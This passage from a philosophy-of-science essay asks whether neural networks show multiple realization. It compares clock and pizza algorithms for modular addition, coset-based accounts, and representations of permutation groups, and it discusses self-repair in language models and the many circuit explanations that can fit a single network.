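The integral runs over the full circle, and ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. The integral turns the half-angle of the midpoint on the left into the full angle of the sum on the right. A real network estimates this integral with a limited number of neurons, each contributing something like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the estimate was off by only 3 to 5 percent.

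They also found that the clock formula fitted this network's logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network's attention was constant. When they considered only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the result reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula. This happens because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. Like Model A's companion circles, this weak response raises the score of the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite, so the total score depends less on the difference between them.

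A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like a clock's. This weakens any classification that relies on logits alone, including one based on distance irrelevance. Model A's logits did show the pizza pattern, possibly because Zhong and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than Yip and colleagues (2 instead of 0.01). If weight decay suppresses the companions, as Zhong and colleagues conjectured, a weaker setting would leave more of them.

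### What the architecture changes

Model A and Model B differ in their attention as well as their random seeds. As with the induction heads of GPT-2 and Anthropic's models, the contrast is therefore evidence of multiple realization across designs, but not within a single design.

Zhong and colleagues explored the range between the two models with an attention rate, which sets a weighted mixture of constant and standard attention. Attention is fully constant at a rate of 0, as in Model A, and fully standard at 1, as in Model B. They trained many one-layer networks, each with a random attention rate. In one set of experiments, they also varied the width (the number of values in each embedding) from 32 to 512.

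Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm above a certain threshold. That threshold rose almost linearly with network width. Zhong and colleagues suggested that extra width improves the neuron layers much more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number at any width. Both algorithms and the shift between them still appeared when the researchers used a different activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

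How a network combines its inputs also affects the solution it learns. In simpler networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues compared adding the two embeddings with concatenating them (placing one list of values after the other). Concatenation generally produced much higher distance irrelevance and more solutions without circles.

A defender of local reduction could again assign a different circuit to each type of network. But the attention rate is continuous, and two networks whose rates differ by a few hundredths can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. To keep one realizer per type, the defender would have to draw the line between types exactly where the algorithm changes, which would be ad hoc without independent reasons to draw it there.

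### Solutions without circles

The comparison of clocks and pizzas covers only networks with circular embeddings, which leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks passed their strict numerical test for circularity, as did between 6 and 12 percent of the networks with two to four layers. In some of the remaining networks the embeddings lay roughly along a line, and in others they followed a looping curve in three dimensions. The researchers did not work out how these networks add.

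*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. The two statements are compatible if circles are common across laboratories and training settings but not universal within any one of them. A network can also fail the test even if some of its embeddings lie on circles, because the test averages over the four largest components. Still, the unexplained networks are a reason for caution about strong universality. Some may use less tidy forms of familiar algorithms, and others may use new ones.

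### What the seed changes

Zhong and colleagues state in their abstract that small changes to settings "and initializations" can lead to different algorithms. Their main experiments cannot show this for initialization alone, because each run had its own attention rate. The most relevant case is a network with standard attention and a width of 1,024, which they obtained "after several tries". It had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by their definition. The need for several tries suggests that the outcome varied at fixed settings, but they did not report how many networks they trained or what the others computed.

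Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention, all of the same design but with different seeds. The seed determined both the initial weights and which pairs the network trained on. Most of the networks had three to five key frequencies, and all possible frequencies were used about equally often across the networks. In 100 of the networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation in terms of integrals requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. The remaining 24 fit the explanation less well, so it covers most seeds but perhaps not all.

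Whether a difference in frequency counts as a difference in realizer depends on how finely one distinguishes realizers. With a prime modulus, renumbering the inputs and outputs can turn a circle of one frequency into a circle of any other. If one network uses only frequency 12 and another only frequency 17, they follow the same steps with the numbers in a different order, much as two corkscrews that differ only in color work the same way. With several circles, renumbering will not always turn one network's set of frequencies into another's, but the steps on each circle remain the same. These results fit weak universality, as do those of Chughtai and colleagues on permutations.

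Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the learning rule, the method by which training turns errors into changes in the weights. Every rule that led a network to generalize produced the same kind of computation with circles, and none produced the pizza algorithm. The number of neurons used changed much more. With the usual rule, a layer of 256 neurons used the equivalent of about 154. When the researchers gave every neuron a training signal of equal strength, the figure rose to 254. The figure varied little between seeds. But their networks concatenate the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had also found high distance irrelevance in networks that do this, so the absence of the pizza algorithm may be due to the design.

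In the largest comparison, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs. One used constant attention, one used standard attention, and two had no attention and either added or concatenated the inputs. Networks with standard attention scored across a wide range on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, and some were indistinguishable from networks with constant attention. Since the networks with standard attention shared their design and training settings, the spread must come from the seed. This shows that chance can move a network along the scale from clock to pizza, and is better evidence for it than the single wide pizza network. It leaves open whether the networks at each end use different algorithms or the same one to different degrees.

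The two attention designs still differed on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the difference between score distributions, with zero meaning identical. For distance irrelevance, the difference between the attention designs was 0.21, compared with 1.1 or more between either of them and the networks that concatenate their inputs. For gradient symmetricity, the difference between the attention designs was 0.78, which is hard to call negligible. How a network combines its inputs therefore seems to matter more than its attention, but attention also makes a difference.

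Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues released. For the neurons that work on a single frequency, they plotted the total input to each neuron, before the activation function, for every pair of numbers. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in a pizza do, rather than the circle that the clock should produce. This casts doubt on whether that network uses the clock. It also lends some support to the broader claim, made in both *On the geometry and topology of representations* and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

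## Whether different algorithms are one algorithm at a higher level

Two mechanisms can differ in their steps and still carry out the same general algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, claims that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This counts against multiple realization only if the differences between the mechanisms are superficial and the shared algorithm describes more than the fact that all these networks add correctly.

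### The Chinese Remainder Theorem and approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem allows one to replace a calculation that has a large modulus with several that have smaller ones. It applies when the large modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor, as 12 is the product of 3 and 4. Adding 8 and 7 modulo 12 then takes three steps:

1. Divide by 3 and add the remainders. The number 8 leaves 2 and 7 leaves 1, which makes 3, or 0 modulo 3. The answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9.
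2. Divide by 4 and add the remainders. The number 8 leaves 0 and 7 leaves 3, which makes 3. The answer must be 3, 7 or 11.
3. Find the only number on both lists, which is 3.

Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. Neither coset identifies the answer, but their overlap does.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem does not help. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. In their account, the total input to a typical first-layer neuron is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. Suppose the frequency is 15. Each number then lies 15/59 of a turn, or about 92 degrees, from the next. Four steps make 60/59 of a turn, which is a full circle plus about 6 degrees. A neuron that responds most strongly to a will therefore respond 99 percent as strongly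 to a − 4 and a + 4, and 98 percent as strongly to a − 8 and a + 8, but hardly at all to a + 1. The numbers reachable from a in a few steps of 4 form an approximate coset.

The step size depends on the frequency. Model A, the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, has its main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, with steps of 7, 20 and 4. (Frequency 44 gives the same circle as 15, run in the opposite direction, because 44 + 15 = 59.) The table shows how strongly each circle would support several answers when the correct one is 28. It uses the clock's cosine formula for simplicity and gives the circles equal weight. The totals were calculated from unrounded values and then rounded.

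| Answer | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 21 or 35 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 8 or 48 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |
| 24 or 32 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.86 |

Different wrong answers come close on each circle, and only 28 scores well on all three. In the general form of the algorithm, a network uses a few frequencies, chosen more or less at random. For each one, it forms neurons that respond to different approximate cosets and raise the scores of all the answers in them. When the scores are added up, the answer that was raised at every frequency has the highest total.

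McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of n, about ln(n) randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer an even chance of beating every wrong answer by at least 15 percent of the correct answer's score. That is 4.1 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 4.5 for 91. The estimate relies on approximations, but it gives the comparison with the theorem a quantitative basis, because the number of smaller calculations in the theorem also grows no faster than the logarithm of the modulus.

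### What the researchers tested

The team trained networks with one to four layers, including the two transformer designs that Zhong and colleagues had used, and examined Model A and Model B directly. They varied the learning rate and weight decay over a wide grid, with ten seeds for each combination. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with the best-fitting waves, all ten networks still answered every pair correctly in many of the combinations. For transformers, this worked after the first layer only when the team added a second kind of wave, one that depends directly on a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in transformers up to a modulus of 4,013 and in networks without attention up to 4,999.

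Zhong and colleagues left the networks without circular embeddings unexplained, but a finding by McCracken and colleagues may account for them. McCracken's team plotted the main components of the embedding two at a time in a network with a modulus of 91. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, and two with different frequencies formed a looping curve. Some apparently exotic solutions may therefore be ordinary circles plotted along mismatched axes. The team says this settles the question for all such embeddings, but its supporting plots come from a single seed.

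The account's weak point is its definition of an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that every wave-like neuron in the first layer responds only to an approximate coset, but they acknowledge that the proof is easy because any wave satisfies the definition. A single wave of frequency 15 is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, so an approximate coset can include almost half of the possible inputs, while an exact coset excludes much more. Evidence that neurons respond to approximate cosets is therefore no stronger than evidence that they respond in waves, which earlier researchers had already reported.

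The treatment of exact cosets raises a similar worry. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which the team cites as strong evidence that networks tend toward the behavior the theorem describes. With a modulus of 91, which is 7 times 13, networks showed no such preference across 100,000 seeds. The team also counts this as support, because it suggests that networks do the same thing whether or not the modulus has factors. Because the team's account fits both results, neither supports it much.

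The number of frequencies is a better test, because some networks fail it. When a network has one hidden layer and receives each number as a fixed code instead of a learned embedding, it uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus. For a modulus of 59, it uses 29 frequencies instead of a handful. These networks also add correctly, so the logarithmic count does not follow from correctness alone. McCracken and colleagues limit their claim to networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer, and say they do not know why the difference arises.

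### A claim that trained networks do not use the clock

McCracken and colleagues allow that clock and pizza circuits may differ greatly at a lower level. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, later made a different and stronger argument, that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur in practice.

The analysis starts from the two waves that a first-layer neuron receives, each with an offset that determines where it peaks. If the offsets for a and b are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's total inputs for all possible pairs of numbers form a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. If the offsets are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither arrangement produces the circle that the clock algorithm requires at this stage. In the 703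 networks of each design, the offsets were nearly equal with both kinds of attention and varied freely only in networks that concatenate their inputs.

The researchers also found that the groups of neurons in Model B, the supposed clock, are most active when a and b are close together. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on this distance as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. But the finding concerns the neurons' summed activity, which the network never calculates. The score that Model B gives the correct answer hardly depends on the distance, so the two models still differ in their output, even if their first layers look alike.

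The result that rules out the clock also assumes that neurons receive only the two separate waves, whereas the clock needs a term that depends on a and b jointly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find such a term in a few neurons of the networks with standard attention, and they conclude that attention works there as "a weak non-linearity". On this evidence, these networks mostly use the pizza algorithm but do a little of the clock's multiplication, so the two designs would differ in degree.

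### Networks that combine permutations

Permutations provide a second test of whether one description can cover many networks. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for any finite group, meaning a finite set of operations that one can combine and undo. Modular addition is one example and reordering five objects is another. The algorithm relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the operations:

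1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into their matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined operation, ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c equals ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock algorithm. For permutations of five objects, the most useful representations are the "standard" one, which uses four-by-four matrices, and the "sign" one, which uses a single number, 1 or −1. An answer's standard score is the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. Its sign score is 1 if it differs from the correct answer by an even number of swaps, and −1 if by an odd number.

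| Answer | Objects in the right place | Standard score | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Two objects swapped | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Three objects rotated among themselves | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every object misplaced | 0 | −1 | 1 or −1 |

The closest wrong answers have two objects swapped, and the sign score counts against these answers. This may be why the standard and sign representations often occur together. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the two representations accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logits. Of its 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, 7 were used for the sign representation, and 2 were never active. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encodes the standard matrix for ab made the network perform worse than guessing.

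The algorithm recurred in all seven groups that the researchers tried, including modular addition, the rotations and reflections of polygons, and permutations of five and six objects. For each group, they trained two architectures with four seeds each. The matrices of the representations that each network used accounted for at least 94 percent of the variation in its embeddings.

Networks varied in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds on five objects, most learned the sign and standard representations, while others learned one with four dimensions or either of two with five. None learned the one with six. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simple representations more often, but the number of dimensions only loosely predicted which ones they learned. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than a close relative that performs better for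 the same total size of weights. Transformers used fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Networks did consistently learn the sign representation first.

This variation is why Chughtai and colleagues found only weak universality. It is also more fundamental than the variation in frequencies for modular addition, where renumbering can turn one circle into another. No relabeling of the permutations can turn a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one. Two networks that use different representations may therefore rank the wrong answers differently, even though both follow the three steps.

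### Matrices or cosets

Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found that the networks use circuits based on cosets, and took this to refute the claim that networks universally multiply matrices.

The idea works for permutations much as it does for remainders. If b moves the first object to the fourth place, and a moves whatever is in the fourth place to the second, then ab moves the first object to the second place. Of the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 do this, and they form a coset. A network that detects this move raises the scores of all 24. Four such facts, each about a different object, identify the permutation.

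If every coset of this kind adds one point to the answers in it, an answer's total is the number of objects it puts in the right place. Apart from the constant, this is the standard score in the table above, so logits cannot show whether a network multiplies standard matrices or combines cosets. Evidence about individual neurons would be more informative, because a neuron that detects a coset should respond equally to all its members, whereas one that carries an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries would usually respond at many different levels.

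The matrix account is also least complete for the neurons. Chughtai and colleagues explicitly showed how neurons perform the multiplication, but only for one-dimensional representations. In the neurons that work on the standard representation, the matrix for ab accounts for 11 percent of the variation, while the separate matrices for a and b account for 77 percent. McCracken and colleagues suggest that cosets explain how simple neurons perform the multiplication.

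Wilson Wu and colleagues sought a unified account of these networks in 2024. McCracken and colleagues offer another, that networks trained on any group learn exact or approximate cosets. They tested this only for modular addition and relied on Stander's results for permutations, so their claim about other groups remains a conjecture. Chughtai and colleagues had already proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and permutations. Because the same networks can be unified in at least two ways, the success of either account is weak evidence that it describes what the networks have in common.

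The two teams may only be describing their networks differently, since they trained them under the same conditions. Their disagreement doesn't show that the networks themselves differ.

### The dispute over grain

Whether these networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes it. Level of detail is also central to William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's objection that philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that mental and neural types match across species when both are described at the same level of detail. Applied to modular addition, their objection would be that "adds two numbers" is a very coarse description of the function, while "multiplies" and "takes absolute values" are fine descriptions of the mechanism. Described more coarsely, both mechanisms are approximate versions of the same theorem.

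McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this strategy can defeat itself. A brain area can be the same type in humans and macaques because anatomists use both function and anatomy to define it. To include artificial networks, one would have to ignore anatomy and define the prefrontal cortex as whatever performs executive function. The mental state would then match a single "brain" state, but McGrath and Russin call this victory "pyrrhic" because that state would itself be a functional kind that tissue, silicon or something else could realize.

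The approximate theorem is open to the same reply. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they describe earlier mechanisms as different realizations of one template. In an appendix, they even place it at the level of what a system computes rather than how the system computes it. If so, modular addition has one realizer at a coarse level of description, but the clock and pizza algorithms are different realizations of it.

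The reply is weaker when the coarse description is still specific about the mechanism. There are many levels of description between exact weights and function alone, and one way to compare them is to ask which networks each would exclude.

| Description | Networks that add correctly but do not fit it |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer for every pair | None |
| Turns positions of a and b on circles into the position of their sum | A network that memorizes every answer |
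| Does so with a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus | Also networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes |
| Does so by averaging the positions and doubling the angle | Also clocks, and networks that keep a and b separate |
| Has a particular set of weights | Practically every other network |

The first description gives no information about mechanism. The second gives only a little, because any network that places numbers on circles and adds correctly satisfies it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely on this level of description when they argue that all four of their designs carry out one map from a torus to a circle. That map is modular addition written in the circles' coordinates.

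A higher-level description avoids this problem if some correct networks don't fit it and if it predicts what happens when researchers intervene on those that do. The approximate theorem can meet the second condition. In the Model A example, removing the circle with frequency 17 would leave 8 and 48 as the closest rivals to the correct answer, 28. If the account is right, the network's wrong answers should then often be off by 20. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a network that had memorized its answers.

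### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro's 2000 objection to multiple realizability concerns function as well as mechanism. If two things do the same job through the same causally relevant properties, as corkscrews that differ only in color do, they are not distinct realizations. If they share few such properties, few laws are true of both, and those laws will be what Shapiro calls "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Science then has little reason to group them as one kind. The dilemma fits the clock and pizza algorithms well because they give the same answers but different logits.

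One can argue that the clock and the simple pizza perform two different functions. Unlike the clock, the simple pizza gives the correct answer a much lower logit when the two input numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, so slight noise would cause errors on particular pairs. Training also acts on the logits, since it rewards a network for raising the correct answer's probability even when that answer already ranks first. If the function is to produce the logits, there are two functions with one realizer each. Mark Couch notes that scientists who discover a difference between two brains typically then look for a difference in what the brains do, and researchers who looked for such a difference between these networks found one.

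One argument that the two models compute the same function is that both give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The logits are part of how a network arrives at its answer. If different logits meant different functions, two clocks with different frequencies would not share a function either, and almost every seed would produce its own. This would rule out multiple realization by definition. It would also leave universality with nothing to explain, because separately trained networks would have no common function to converge on.

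The difference in logits is not essential to the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues analyzed doubles the midpoint's angle, but its logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula.

The other half of the dilemma is whether the clock and pizza algorithms share any interesting laws. Both give correct answers, but this is as trivial as the fact that Shapiro's mousetraps all catch mice. More interestingly, in both algorithms neurons form groups by frequency, and the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. It took experiments to discover these generalizations, and the second is false of some networks that add correctly.

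Shapiro could answer that such laws hold because the two mechanisms share so many causally relevant properties, which makes them poor examples of distinct realizations. This is the strongest version of his objection, but it overlooks the differences between individual steps. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles and compare the result with every possible answer, and the common laws come from these steps. Between them, one algorithm multiplies and the other uses absolute values. That difference helps produce the same answer, as Polger and Shapiro's test requires. Two mechanisms can therefore share enough to support real laws and still differ in a way that is relevant to multiple realization.

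Carl Gillett's reply to Shapiro supports the same conclusion. He argues that Shapiro assumes a "flat" view of realization, on which the realized property and its realizers belong to the same individual. Gillett instead allows the realizers to be properties of that individual's parts. A network can add numbers even though none of its neurons does, so the neurons in two networks can work differently while the networks have the same function.

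### Whether clock and pizza are two realizers

Considered as abstract algorithms, clock and pizza are two realizers of one function. They use different operations to reach the same answers, except where pizza needs extra circles to break ties. They remain distinct even if both are described as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, because the theorem does not specify how a network computes the position of the sum. This supports multiple realizability, which is a claim about what is possible.

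The evidence that training produces both clocks and pizzas is weaker than Zhong and colleagues supposed. There is good evidence for pizzas in networks with constant attention, but the best-known clocks may be pizzas with some multiplication added. If so, Model A and Model B differ in how much their attention contributes, and whether they count as two realizers depends on where one draws a line on a continuous scale. Measuring how much of the sum's position each network computes by multiplication would help show whether networks trained from different seeds fall into two clusters or spread evenly between the extremes.

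Networks that concatenate their inputs are a better candidate for a second realizer. Their first layer forms a torus, while the first layer of networks that add or average their inputs forms a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard these as one class, since flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. But flattening loses information: on a 12-hour clock, the opposite pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) fall on the same point of the disc but on different points of the torus. The later layers of a network with a disc have to recover this distinction from its other circles, a step that a network with a torus doesn't need. This difference remains even in a fairly coarse description of the networks. However, it arises between architectures, so it supports ordinary multiple realization and has no bearing on the radical version.

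## Several mechanisms, or several explanations, within one network

Horgan's most extreme case is a single system that has different realizers at the same moment. A network would be an example if it contained two circuits that could each perform the same function alone. The copies of the "pizza" algorithm that run in parallel in a modular addition network don't qualify, because none of them can do the addition alone.

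Two findings seem more likely to support Horgan's thesis. When researchers delete an important part of a language model, other parts often make up for much of the loss, as if the model had a backup mechanism. When researchers search a small network for every explanation of its behavior that passes their tests, they usually find a great many. But one mechanism can fit several explanations, so finding many explanations is not by itself evidence for the thesis.

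### The Hydra effect

Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit that ends in three attention heads, the name movers, which copy the right name to the output. They also found eight backup name movers, which compensate when the first three are deleted. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong name by 2.57. Deleting the three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Deleting them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

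McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output for a different statement. For each layer, they compared its direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls after the replacement. For most layers and statements, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

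The researchers traced the difference to two responses. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer once an earlier one was gone, which they named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Wang's team had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

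### Repair without a replacement

An attention layer that takes over a task might be a second realizer, but an MLP layer that just stops lowering the logit is not. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an example similar to this one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher deletes the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage, although nothing has replaced the missing component.

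This affects the Hydra study's result for layer 23, where compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely and explained 92 percent of the variation. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers whose opposing effect weakened.

Rushing and Nanda deleted single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. Part of the repair came from normalization, the step where a model rescales the residual stream before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this alone offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

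Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works by releasing opposition that was already present. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, they turned the signal down by degrees. Let λ be the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal. The contribution of a later component was then roughly

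own + γλ

where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for that component. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, so the component moved towards supporting the correct verdict as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2's name-copying circuit behaved in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensating components do not switch on after a deletion, but act as counterweights all along.

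However, a component can fit the straight-line formula whether or not it is a backup. Suppose γ is −0.3 and "own" is 0. The component then opposes the correct verdict by 0.3 in the intact model and contributes nothing once the signal is gone, so it has only stopped opposing. If "own" is 0.3 instead, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the signal is gone, exactly as a dormant backup would.

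Layers often oppose each other even when nothing has been deleted. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The stronger the earlier layer's output, the stronger the correction. Deleting a layer in such a model would therefore also remove the next layer's correction, which would look like partial self-repair. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

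### Duplicates or alternatives

Some components appear to take over from deleted ones. Gong and colleagues deleted the three name movers, then fixed the heads their method had identified as backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the repair depends on a change in these heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recovered 0.97 logits after the deletion of ten heads that retrieve information. Components outside the set of heads known to suppress copying contributed 0.51 of this. That share is an upper limit on true replacement, because it could include MLP neurons that merely reduced their opposition.

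A component can take over a job without doing it differently. Wang's team originally thought that name movers and backups were meaningfully different, but Rushing and Nanda point out that the backups also move names in other kinds of text. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers usually act on it first because they are in earlier layers. On this evidence, the two groups are duplicates and so fail Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization. Rushing and Nanda did not compare the steps by which each head selects a name, so a difference could still emerge.

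Even then, the difference would concern only the last step. Both groups read a signal from earlier parts of the circuit, and deleting the name movers leaves those parts intact. GPT-2 would have two realizers for copying the name to the output, but not for determining which name to copy.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain such duplicates by what they call iterative inference, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can perform a given task, and the first to detect that it needs doing performs it and signals that it is done. If a researcher deletes that head, the task remains undone, so a later head performs it. The hypothesis fits the name movers, but they mention anecdotal evidence that previous-token and induction heads have no such backups.

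Some models copy a word by two routes, one token by token and the other by meaning. These routes are a better candidate for multiple realization because their steps differ, but researchers would have to show that each still works when the other is missing.

### What causal alignment means

Deleting parts of a network shows which ones it needs. To find out which algorithm those parts carry out, many researchers use causal alignment, which compares how the network and a proposed algorithm respond to the same changes.

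At least two algorithms compute the function "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is, and outputs 1 if either condition is true.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons records whether at least one input is 1. The test has three steps:

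1. Run the network on one pair of inputs, but give the chosen neurons the activity they have on a different pair.
2. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by replacing its answer to "is at least one input 1?" with the answer for the other pair.
3. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The table shows the results expected if the neurons record the answer to a question from one algorithm or the other.

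| Inputs (a, b) | Activity taken from | Output if the neurons record "at least one is 1" | Output if the neurons record "only a is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The first swap cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, but the second can. With enough swaps, one might hope that only one algorithm would survive.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

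Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this hope on networks small enough to search systematically. They trained the networks on simple logical functions of two inputs and looked for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every circuit (any part of the network that gives the right answers by itself) and every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that aligned perfectly with its intermediate steps.

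The researchers looked most closely at a network with two layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or". It contained 85 circuits that made no errors. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also tested whether two algorithms aligned with the network. Both aligned perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons.

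| Neurons per layer | Circuit interpretations (median) | Perfect alignments (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect alignment. The numbers of interpretations and alignments fell as networks had to learn more logical functions at once, up to four, and then leveled off.

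These totals are not counts of mechanisms, because any part of the network that answers correctly counts as a circuit, and adding one harmless connection to a circuit produces another. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible pairs of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists do not conclude from this that a pendulum swings by two mechanisms.

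Some of the circuits might still be genuine alternatives. If two of them shared no neurons and each worked without the other, the network would meet the condition for having two realizers at once. The published counts don't distinguish such pairs from circuits that share most of their parts.

### Non-unique circuits in language models

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but they show signs of the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same model behavior equally well. A model's answer depends on the sum of many small contributions from its components. There are so many ways to select components that some selections will add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals don't change the answer if it scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The proof shows that such circuits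 exist, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as separate mechanisms.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. The results also depended on how the researchers removed a neuron's contribution. Setting its activity to zero gave completely different results from replacing it with activity from another text.

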